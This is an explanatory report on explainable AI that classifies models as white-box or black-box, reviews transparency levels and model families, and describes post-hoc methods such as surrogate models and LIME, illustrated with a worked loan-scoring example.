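# Classifying explainable AI: white-box models, post-hoc explanation, and the questions what, who, when, why, where and how

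## What explainable AI means and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, where a program learns its rules from data instead of being given them by a programmer. Banks use such programs to score loan applicants, and courts use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some XAI researchers build models simple enough for a person to read. Others leave a complicated model unchanged and develop separate methods to explain it afterwards. Interest spread among researchers from about 2017, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of some 400 publications whose definitions later authors still quote.

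### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set using data. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write it as ȳ = f(θ, x), where x is the input, θ stands for the parameters and ȳ is the output. Training searches for values of θ that make the outputs fit known cases. The parameters then stay fixed, and the function can process new cases.

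Take an imaginary bank that has fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to its past loan decisions. For each applicant the model computes a score:

z = −1 + 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.8 × late payments + 0.1 × years in job

It then converts the score z into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^−z), which lies between 0 and 1. The parameters are −1, 0.04, −0.8 and 0.1. The bank approves a loan when the probability is at least 0.5, which happens when z is at least zero.

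One applicant has an income of 30 thousand, two late payments and three years in the job. Her score is −1 + 1.2 − 1.6 + 0.3 = −1.1, which gives a probability of about 0.25, so the bank refuses her. With no late payments, her score would have been 0.5 and her probability about 0.62, enough for approval. With one late payment, her score would have been −0.3 and the bank would still have refused her. The example is useful because the whole model fits on one line and anyone can check the results with a calculator.

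### Why people cannot follow some models

A neural network consists of many small calculations, each similar to the loan score. Each one adds up weighted inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. No single calculation is harder than the bank's formula, but the values in the middle layers have no labels such as "income" or "late payments", and there are far too many of them for a person to follow. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's language model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take nearly 89,000 years to read at one per second.

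Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, attributes the opacity of deep learning to its highly recursive structure, and cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The loan formula stays within that limit, but a large network is far too large for anyone, including its builders, to work through. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that people at the leading companies still admitted this.

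The field calls a model a black box when a person cannot follow its workings, and size and structure are only one reason this may happen. Rudin counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary. If the bank keeps its formula secret, the arithmetic is as easy as before, but the refused applicant cannot do it. The model is then a black box to her, though not to the bank's statisticians. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black-box model relative to a person, who may be a developer, an expert in the field of use or an ordinary user.

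### Two senses of "white-box"

The opposite term, "white box", is also used in two senses. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) define white-box models as those that humans can easily interpret, such as decision trees, which reach an output through a sequence of simple tests, and linear regressions. They add that a black-box model can be hard to understand even when its mathematical formula is known. Das and Rad instead call a deep learning model a white box if its parameters and architecture are known, but they warn that this knowledge alone does not make the model explainable.

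The second usage comes from security and software testing and is now common in AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the full system, including its weights (the network's parameters) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and can train it further.

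Kimi K3 is a white box in one sense and a black box in the other. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Moonshot AI had released the model's weights and that developers anywhere could download, run and adapt it. Anyone with enough hardware therefore has white-box access. But nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights and see why the model produced a particular sentence, so it is a black box in Bello and colleagues' sense. The bank's secret formula is the reverse case, because it is easy to understand but closed to inspection.

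Access to a network's internals is still useful. Casper and colleagues argue that explanations produced from queries alone are often unreliable, and that an auditor who can examine the internals has stronger tools. But those tools are separate methods, and someone has to apply them to the network and check the results, so access alone does not provide an explanation.

From here on, "white-box model" means a model that a person can understand from its own structure, and the other sense appears only as "white-box access". The literature also calls white-box models transparent, intrinsic, ante-hoc, inherently interpretable or glass-box. None of these terms marks a sharp boundary. Bello and colleagues concede that a person cannot understand a decision tree with thousands of branches, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues therefore grade white-box models by levels of transparency.

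### DARPA's definition and what it leaves out

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the agency defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The intended user depends on the system to do a job. One of the paper's examples is an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue an activity that an algorithm has flagged.

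DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. Older AI systems, which followed explicit logical rules, could print a trace of their inference steps. Gunning and Aha judge that those systems fell short of what users needed, because a summary of inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. They therefore propose to measure explanations by their effect on people, including how well users perform a task and whether their trust is appropriate. Appropriate trust can mean less trust, as when an explanation leads an analyst to discard a false alarm.

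Most later authors quote a different sentence, from DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the 2016 call for proposals. It gives the programme's goal as techniques that let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the sentence with small changes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a definition and object that it covers understanding and trust but omits other purposes for which people want explanations. They name causality (whether a pattern in the data might reflect cause and effect), transferability (whether the model would work in another setting), informativeness, fairness and confidence. For example, the refused applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the decision was fair, which DARPA's sentence does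 not mention.

The criticism is right if the sentence is read as a definition, but DARPA wrote it as a goal for a military research programme. Gunning and Aha's definition comes closer to meeting the objection, because a user who knows a system's weaknesses and can anticipate its behaviour has some basis for judging confidence and transferability. It still leaves out fairness and causality.

### Explanation for an audience

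Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons a person gives to make something easy for others to understand. They replace the person with a model and note that the result is ambiguous in two ways, because both which details are right and whether they make the matter clear depend on the audience. They therefore include the audience in their own definition, which calls an AI system explainable if, for a particular audience, it supplies "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

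Under this definition, unlike a purely technical one, the same model can need no explanation for one group and a good deal for another. Their example is logistic regression, which meets every test of a transparent model, yet non-experts may need charts or other aids to make sense of it. They cite a study in which users who received results as probabilities estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases, against 46% for users who received natural frequencies. By that evidence, the refused applicant would understand "25 out of 100 applicants like you" better than "a probability of 0.25", although both carry the same information.

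The definition names no purpose, despite the complaint about DARPA; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say only that it assumes various purposes implicitly. It also does not require the details to be true, so a bank could satisfy it by giving every refused applicant the same clear and soothing story. Their glossary requires an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the system that makes the decision, a condition the definition omits. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) fixes both problems by defining an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is then explainable only if some such representation is accurate, the audience understands the language, and the purpose is met. Bello and colleagues, also writing in 2025, still quote the older definition and remark that there is no consensus on what an explanation is.

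### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a misuse. They define interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active, and covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies or details its internal functions. The loan formula is highly interpretable as it stands. If the bank adds a letter that lists the reasons for each refusal, the letter belongs to explainability. The distinction is useful, but they do not keep to it strictly. Their glossary also describes interpretability as an ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which sounds active.

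Other authors define these terms differently. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to a person or respects what experts know about the subject. She uses "explainable" machine learning to mean fitting a second model to explain a black box, a practice she opposes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* distinguishes the terms in much the same way. Under these definitions the bank's formula is not explainable AI, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a standard example of what the field studies.

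*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) finds that surveys often use "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the reasons behind specific outputs. In its own study of business users, it replaces both terms with "ease of understanding". *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) takes explainability to mean mathematical unambiguity, concludes that opaque statistical systems can never have it, and says that the real issue is interpretability.

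The disagreement concerns more than labels. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) sorts the literature into rival positions, two of which make opposite claims about which property implies the other. In one, a model whose mechanism is transparent can explain its outputs by default. In the other, explainable models are interpretable by default, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation, often because a valid explanation would have to be causal. The loan formula, for example, gives a complete account of how the bank's model reached −1.1, but it does not establish that late payments cause people to default, as a causal explanation would require. Where the distinction matters below, this report uses the terms according to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' contrast between passive and active.

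### Local and global explanations, and the use of a taxonomy

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation for the model as a whole. "Why was a particular person's loan application rejected?" is how *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* illustrates the local kind. For the applicant above, the answer is that two late payments took 1.6 points off a score that needed only 1.1 more. A global explanation of the same model would state that every late payment costs any applicant 0.8 points, as much as a fall of 20 thousand in income. (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "local" a little more loosely, for explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour.)

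Even in a model this small, the two can differ. A second late payment lowers this applicant's probability of approval from about 0.43 to 0.25. Someone with an income of 100 thousand, a new job and no late payments starts at 0.95, and a first late payment lowers that only to 0.90. The rule about points holds for both applicants, but no single figure describes how much a late payment lowers the probability. In a neural network, where inputs interact, a statement that is true of one case may be false of another.

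Researchers have developed many explanation methods, but Bello and colleagues point out that no single one suits every case. A taxonomy helps people choose among them. Zhong's loan applicant wants to know why the system refused her, whether the refusal was fair and what she could change to get a different result, and a method that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. Some labels, such as "local", describe what a method can deliver. Others describe what it needs. A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific one relies on the structure of a particular type of model. DARPA similarly sorted its projects to give future developers a range of design options.

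Zhong notes that placing a method in his framework does not establish that its explanations are faithful to the model or that anyone understands them. A procedure that combines several techniques can also have several labels at once. Classifications differ in which distinction they make first. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin with the model and ask whether a person can understand it as built or needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Other researchers begin with the explanation and ask what it explains, to whom, when, why, where and how.

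## Classifying by the model: white-box and black-box

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues took the first division of their survey, between "transparent" models and post-hoc explainability, from two earlier papers. They also took most of their vocabulary from those papers, but changed one definition.

### Origins in 2016 and 2018

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the term. He sorted the properties that researchers seemed to have in mind into two groups. Transparency is about how the model works. Post-hoc explanations give other useful information about a trained model, for example by pointing to similar past cases, but may leave its mechanism obscure. Lipton illustrated the difference with people, who can give reasons for a decision although nobody can trace it through their brains. He added that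 people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He did not think the division was absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to find out what particular parameters do, which is a question about the mechanism.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, made a similar distinction between two problems. In reverse engineering, a black box b already exists and the researcher must reconstruct an explanation from its decisions. In the design of explanations, the researcher starts from training data D, with no black box, and looks for a learning procedure that returns a comprehensible model c. In their notation, reverse engineering a whole model means finding a function f such that f(b, D) = c, while design means finding a learner L such that L(D) = c. Both can produce the same kind of model, such as a decision tree,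 but a reverse-engineered tree only imitates b, so someone has to check how closely it does so, whereas a designed tree makes the decisions itself. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes the same two problems and treats reverse engineering as harder because the data scientist has to explain a model that others designed.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues equate this pair with their own. The two pairs are close, but Guidotti and colleagues classify what the researcher is doing, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify the model. For example, a small tree that imitates a neural network is both a transparent model and a product of reverse engineering.

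### Three levels of transparency

Lipton distinguished three levels at which a model can be transparent, and the later survey kept his names for them.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The loan formula is simulatable, as the refused applicant's score showed.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. In the loan formula, 0.8 is the number of points the formula deducts for a late payment. If the bank replaced "late payments" with an index that its data scientists had blended from forty account statistics, the arithmetic would be just as short, but nobody could say what the 0.8 stood for. A coefficient can mislead even when its input is plain. Lipton points out that a linear model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or a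 lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models*, note that when inputs are correlated, a coefficient no longer shows how much its own input contributes.

Algorithmic transparency is the term whose definition changed. Lipton applied it to training. Statisticians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, even on data they have not yet seen, but nobody can guarantee this for a deep network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define the term as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, and require that mathematical analysis can fully explore the model.

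Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. Lipton claimed no such order, and it fails under his definitions. If the bank renamed its three inputs V1, V2 and V3 and kept no record of what they meant, a person could still do the sum, so the model would be simulatable in Lipton's sense but not decomposable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rule out this case by requiring a model to be decomposable before it can count as simulatable.

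The lowest of the survey's nested levels, algorithmic transparency, is less clearly defined. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say deep networks lack it because of their error surface, meaning the way a model's error varies with its parameters, but that is a fact about training. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that revealing all the operations and parameters of a trained network gives a perfectly complete explanation, though not a readable one. So if a mathematical specification is enough, neural networks qualify for the lowest level. If the level requires guarantees about training, many small decision trees fail it, because the usual procedures for growing them choose one test at a time and often miss the best tree overall. The survey's levels therefore nest only if the lowest one stays vague. In practice, people classify models mostly by the two upper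 levels, which are also the ones a bank can check.

### Counting the steps

Simulatability depends on size, so it can be quantified. A decision tree of depth 3 reaches a leaf, the end point that holds the output, after at most three yes-or-no questions. Each question doubles the number of possible end points, so the tree has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. At depth 10, the limit is 1,024. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often by a vote.

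| Model | Size of the whole model | Work for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | 4 parameters | 3 products and a sum |
| Tree of depth 3 | up to 7 tests and 8 leaves | up to 3 tests |
| Tree of depth 10 | up to 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves | up to 10 tests |
| 500 trees of depth 10 | up to 511,500 tests and 512,000 leaves | up to 5,000 tests and a vote |
| ResNet, a network that classifies images | about 50 million parameters | about 10 billion operations |

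The figures for ResNet come from Gilpin and colleagues. A person working at one step per second would need about 83 minutes to follow the 500 trees to a single output, and more than 300 years to follow ResNet.

The tree of depth 10 is hard to classify. Ten tests are easy to follow, so a loan officer could show any applicant exactly how the tree produced its decision. But the officer could not hold 1,024 leaves in mind and say how the tree treats applicants in general. Lipton suggested that simulatability may come in two varieties, one that depends on the size of the whole model and another that depends on the work needed for a single output. The tree is too big to meet the first standard, but following it to a single output is barely harder than working through the loan formula.

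Nobody has fixed a threshold. Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective but thinks the limits of human thought keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude. That range is narrow enough to classify the loan formula and ResNet, but not the larger trees. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers usually use rough measures of size, such as the depth of a tree, the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the number of conditions in a rule. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested a different measure, the number of operations a model performs, by having people work through trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. A later section covers experiments of this kind.

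### The six white-box families

Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature recognised only three kinds of model as interpretable: decision trees, rules and linear models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list six families. Their summary table has a column for each of three levels of transparency. In most rows, the columns show how a family's models become less transparent as they grow, not three properties that each model has at once. A small model can be understood as a whole, a larger one only in pieces, and a still larger one only with mathematical tools.

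| Family | How it reaches an output | What costs it simulatability | What costs it decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | Adds up weighted inputs | Too many inputs and interactions | Inputs or interactions too complex to read |
| Decision trees | Follows a path of tests to a leaf | Too many branches | Still greater size and complex relations between features |
| Nearest neighbours | Copies the majority outcome among the K most similar past cases | Very high K or too many variables | A similarity measure that nobody can take apart |
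| Rules | Applies if-then statements | Too many rules | Rules with too many conditions |
| Additive models | Adds up one curve per input | Complex interactions between inputs | Curves and interactions that need mathematical tools |
| Bayesian models | Combines probabilities along a network of linked variables | Too many linked variables | Links that make no sense even one by one |

How easy rules are to read depends largely on how they are arranged. In an ordered list, the seventh rule applies only if the first six did not, so a reader has to know those six to understand it. In an unordered set, each rule can be read alone, but two rules may give the same applicant opposite answers, so the designer needs a way to settle conflicts. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions a case has to pass is a better measure of an ordered list's complexity than its length.

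An additive model generalises the loan formula. It might replace 0.04 × income with a curve that rises steeply at low incomes and then flattens, and the bank could print one such curve for each input. This works well for yes-or-no decisions, but Mumuni and Mumuni warn that it breaks down with more than two possible outputs, because the model converts all their scores into probabilities together. Suppose three outputs each start with a probability of 0.33, and an input adds 1 point to the first output's score and 2 points to the second's. The first output's curve goes up, but its probability falls to about 0.24.

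Bayesian models grow much as decision trees do. A typical one is a diagram in which arrows link, say, diseases to symptoms, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A symptom's table has 8 rows if three yes-or-no variables point to it, and 1,024 if ten do.

Nearest-neighbour models fit the scheme worst. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that their transparency depends on the features, the value of K and the measure of similarity. The number of stored cases surely matters too. If the bank keeps 10,000 old applications, reproducing one decision by hand would mean measuring 10,000 distances, which is more work than running 500 trees. But the decision is easy to explain, because the bank can show the applicant the five old cases that determined it. The approach in Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine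 learning, suits such a model better. Molnar asks separately whether people can interpret the entire model, parts of it, or its single predictions. He would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, if he used the term at all.

### The five black-box families

The other five families are tree ensembles, support vector machines, and multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent neural networks. Convolutional networks are common for images, and recurrent networks are used for sequences such as text. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary in a space of many dimensions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rate all five families as not transparent at any level and mark post-hoc analysis as "Needed". They also list the usual kinds of post-hoc analysis, which the next section describes.

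Tree ensembles are the most instructive of the five because their components, decision trees, are on the white-box list. The bank's officer could follow any one of the 500 trees, but according to the survey, combining them removes every form of transparency.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines, among other questions, how hard it is for a computer to check whether a given set of features is sufficient for an output, meaning that the output would stay the same whatever values the other features took. For a single tree or a single linear model, the check takes polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as the model grows. For ensembles of either type, the paper proves that the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Keeping the number of trees small makes the check easier, but keeping each tree small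 generally does not. With linear models, the problem remains hard even for an ensemble of two.

This supports the survey on the main point, that the difficulty comes from the combination and not from the parts. It is weaker evidence about people, because Bassan and colleagues' results describe how the work grows as the number of inputs increases, and nobody would struggle with two loan formulas that use the same three inputs.

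A person can also read some ensembles. Molnar mentions boosted trees, whose outputs are added up, when each tree contains a single test. Suppose the bank uses 500 of these trees, and each one tests one input (income, late payments or years in the job) and contributes some number of points. Grouping the trees by input and adding up each group gives three step-shaped curves, so the ensemble is something like an additive model.

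Neural networks have a similar exception, since Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit that a network with a single unit is simulatable. The loan formula could count as such a network. Lipton concludes more generally that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, reproduce most of the survey's table but caution that the distinction is not binary. They explain the conventional labels partly by habits of use, since hardly anyone now deploys a network with one unit. A family's name is therefore a good guide to how transparent its models are at the sizes people normally use, but classifying a particular model still requires looking at it.

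### The case for asking about the model first

A bank can apply this scheme before it has made any decisions. Molnar notes that interpretability by design depends on the learning algorithm, which restricts its search to models of a readable form. Whoever chooses the algorithm can therefore know in advance what form the model will take. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts its candidates by Lipton's three levels, keeps ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. A depth limit of three guarantees at most eight leaves, whatever the data.

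The scheme also helps the bank budget for explanations. If the model is white-box, the bank can read the reasons for a decision directly from the model. If it is black-box, the bank must choose a second method, run it, and check that its results are right, and it should budget for this work before anyone signs a contract. Questions about audience and purpose are also worth asking early, but their answers vary from one reader to the next, whereas the depth of a decision tree is the same for every reader.

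The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses the scheme this way in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, which lists 11 techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly black-box: ensemble methods, random forests (a type of tree ensemble), support vector machines and neural networks. The ICO advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models. It says they should use a black box only if they have thought through the risks beforehand and supplementary tools can explain the model well enough for their field. It adds that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely dictate a fully transparent system.

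The ICO's *Algorithmic techniques*, an annex to the same guidance, notes that each rating falls as a regression gains features, a tree gains nodes or a list of rules gets longer. The division is therefore already used as a purchasing rule, with warnings about size. A later section covers the dispute over whether the bank gives up accuracy by following it.

### Where "not needed" goes wrong

In their table, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark post-hoc analysis as "Not needed" for all six white-box families, including logistic regression. Yet they classify the charts that non-experts may need to understand logistic regression as post-hoc techniques, and they concede that a model can fall under both categories depending on who has to interpret it. If that is right, the survey's first division applies to pairs of a model and a reader rather than to models alone, though the table does not specify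 the reader.

The ICO rates logistic regression as slightly less interpretable than linear regression because its inputs affect the probability through a logarithmic relation, not by simple addition. If the refused applicant asks what "0.8 points" means for her, the bank has to process the coefficient to answer. One standard step is to compute e^−0.8, which is about 0.45, and tell her that each late payment multiplies her odds of approval by 0.45. Molnar asks whether a model that needs this treatment is intrinsically interpretable, and says that the further step from odds to effects on the probability can definitely count as a post-hoc method.

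His other example is the reverse case. In a linear model, an input's contribution relative to the average is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value in the data. If the bank's applicants average half a late payment, the refused applicant's two late payments contribute −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.2 points. This number is also her Shapley value for late payments. Researchers usually treat Shapley values as a post-hoc method for any model, but here the calculation takes one line of arithmetic.

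The entry "Not needed" is defensible if it means only that no second method is needed to estimate what a white-box model did, though readers may need help with the result. A chart or an odds ratio restates the loan formula exactly, and anyone can check it against the coefficients, whereas a simple model that imitates 500 trees is an approximation and may be wrong about them. This distinction is sensible, but the survey does not make it and counts visualisation as post-hoc whether it approximates or not.

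A different objection applies to expert readers as well. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that even trees and rule lists need explanations computed by a machine. Suppose the bank uses a small tree that first tests whether the applicant has any late payments. Whatever the answer, the tree next tests whether her income is at least 50 thousand, and if it is, the bank approves the loan. The two branches differ only below that income. An applicant with one late payment and an income of 60 thousand can trace her path through both tests to the approval. But the late payment made no difference to the decision, and she would have to compare the two branches to find that out.

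In one of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples, a decision-tree path tests five features, but two of them are enough to determine the output. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that the number of unnecessary conditions on a path can be arbitrarily large. They found such conditions in trees from several learning algorithms, in textbook illustrations, and even in trees optimised for sparsity. They also provided algorithms that remove these conditions in negligible time.

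How much surplus conditions matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. A path that contains them still correctly describes how the tree reached its output. A path can have at most two surplus conditions in a tree of depth 3, but up to nine in a tree of depth 10. A doctor who reads ten symptoms when only one decided the case may focus on the wrong ones.

Ordered rule lists are worse, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change to the inputs would change a list's output is NP-complete. Simulatability lets a person work from a model's input to its output, but a refused applicant usually wants to start with the output she hopes for and find the inputs that would produce it. A bank with a long rule list could tell her at once which rule led to her refusal and still need a computer to find out what would get her approved.

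## Six kinds of post-hoc explanation

### The case for explaining a model afterwards

Suppose the bank's 500 trees predict defaults better than any formula it has tried. The bank can keep that accuracy by explaining the trees' predictions afterwards instead of replacing the trees with a white-box model. Lipton counts this as an advantage of the post-hoc approach. He adds that if people are interpretable at all, it is through explanations they give afterwards. Doctors, for example, often cite case studies to support a treatment. He also warns that insisting on transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back health care in the long term.

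In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), among them Rudin, prefer white-box models where they are feasible. But they note that many modern models, including large language models, have no known version that is interpretable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them.

Post-hoc methods can also help people who did not build the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that a company can explain a decision without revealing its trade secrets, and that the recipient need not understand the model's internal logic. Producing the explanation still requires running the model, often thousands of times. A regulator may be able to demand access to the model, but an applicant refused by a bank usually cannot, so she depends on the bank for an explanation.

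The best argument for the approach is that it finds faults that accuracy figures can miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a support vector machine that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. The paper's method, LIME, showed that for one post the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

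The comparison with people is a weaker argument, because people often give false reasons. Lipton himself mentions university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. He warns that someone could, deliberately or not, optimise an algorithm to produce plausible but misleading explanations. A later section covers tests of whether post-hoc explanations are true.

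### Text, visualisation and examples

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations into six kinds: text, visualisation, local explanation, explanation by example, explanation by simplification, and feature relevance. They say each corresponds to a common way people explain things.

A text explanation usually comes from a second model. In one project that Lipton describes, a program learns by trial and reward which actions to take, and another model learns to turn the program's internal state into words. The researchers trained this second model on explanations from human players, so it learned to write what a person would have written, which may not describe why the program acted. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also count methods that produce symbols instead of sentences as text explanations. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) examines a newer approach, in which a language model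 turns the numerical output of another explanation method into prose. Any error in the numbers can pass into the text.

Some visualisations need only a model and a case. For an individual conditional expectation plot, the bank varies one input for one applicant, records the output each time and draws the curve. If the bank varies the refused applicant's income in the loan formula, her probability of approval rises from 0.25 at her actual income of 30 thousand to 0.5 at 57.5 thousand and about 0.71 at 80 thousand. Averaging such curves over many applicants gives a partial dependence plot, which describes the model as a whole.

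Other visualisations use a network's internal workings. Lipton describes researchers who repeatedly altered a picture to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the network had learned from many photographs of animals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found few visualisation methods that work on every type of model, because it is hard to draw a useful picture from inputs and outputs alone. Most of those they found display the results of a feature relevance method.

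To explain a decision by example, the bank needs the trained model and a store of past cases. With a neural network, it can record the values that a hidden layer computes for the new applicant and for each past one, then show her the past applicants whose values are closest to hers. The result looks like the output of a nearest-neighbour model, in which the neighbours determine the decision, but these neighbours are selected after the network has produced its decision and only illustrate which people it treats as similar.

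### Local explanations, simplification and LIME

A saliency map is a typical local explanation. It shows the gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel of one image, meaning how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map highlights the regions to which the output is most sensitive. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

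Explanation by simplification replaces the whole model with a simpler imitation, called a surrogate model. To simplify its 500 trees, the bank could generate random applicants who resemble real ones, let the ensemble decide each case, and train one small tree on those decisions. The bank would then measure the small tree's fidelity, which is how often its output matches the ensemble's. If the two agree on 930 of 1,000 new cases, the fidelity is 93%, and for the other 70 applicants the small tree explains a decision the bank did not make.

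LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case x in terms a person can follow, as a list x′ of ones and zeros. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. LIME then looks for the simple model g, from a family G such as linear models, that minimises

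L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. For linear models, they define the error as

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over altered versions z of the case, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros for z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case grows, and the width σ determines how quickly.

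The procedure has four steps:

1. Perturb: make many altered versions of the case by switching off randomly chosen entries.
2. Query: run the black box on each version and record its output.
3. Weight: give versions close to the original more influence.
4. Fit: choose at most K entries and find the coefficients that minimise the weighted error.

The coefficients are the explanation. Using 5,000 altered versions of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain an output of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an output of an image network took about ten minutes.

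A small case shows the arithmetic. Imagine another lender, whose model is a black box with two inputs. An applicant has more late payments and a lower income than average. Someone queries the model with each combination of her values and the average ones:

| Late payments | Income | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 0.60 |
| hers | average | 0.40 |
| average | hers | 0.50 |
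| hers | hers | 0.20 |

Suppose the weight halves with each input that differs from hers, so that the last row has weight 1, the middle two 0.5 and the first 0.25. The best linear fit gives late payments a coefficient of about −0.27 and income about −0.17. If the weight instead falls to a tenth with each differing input, the coefficients become −0.29 and −0.19. The model and the applicant are the same in both fits, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of σ. In the first fit, the two coefficients add up to −0.43, although her probability is only 0.40 below the average applicant's. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists as limitations of LIME that the results depend on the size of the neighbourhood and the way of sampling, and that the scores do not sum to the difference from the baseline.

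Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case, no linear model will imitate it well. They suggest measuring the linear model's error on the altered versions and reporting it to the user.

### Feature relevance and SHAP

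A feature relevance method scores each input for its influence on the output. One of the oldest, which Breiman devised for random forests, shuffles one input's values among the test cases and measures how much accuracy falls. It needs cases with known outcomes and returns one score per input for the whole model.

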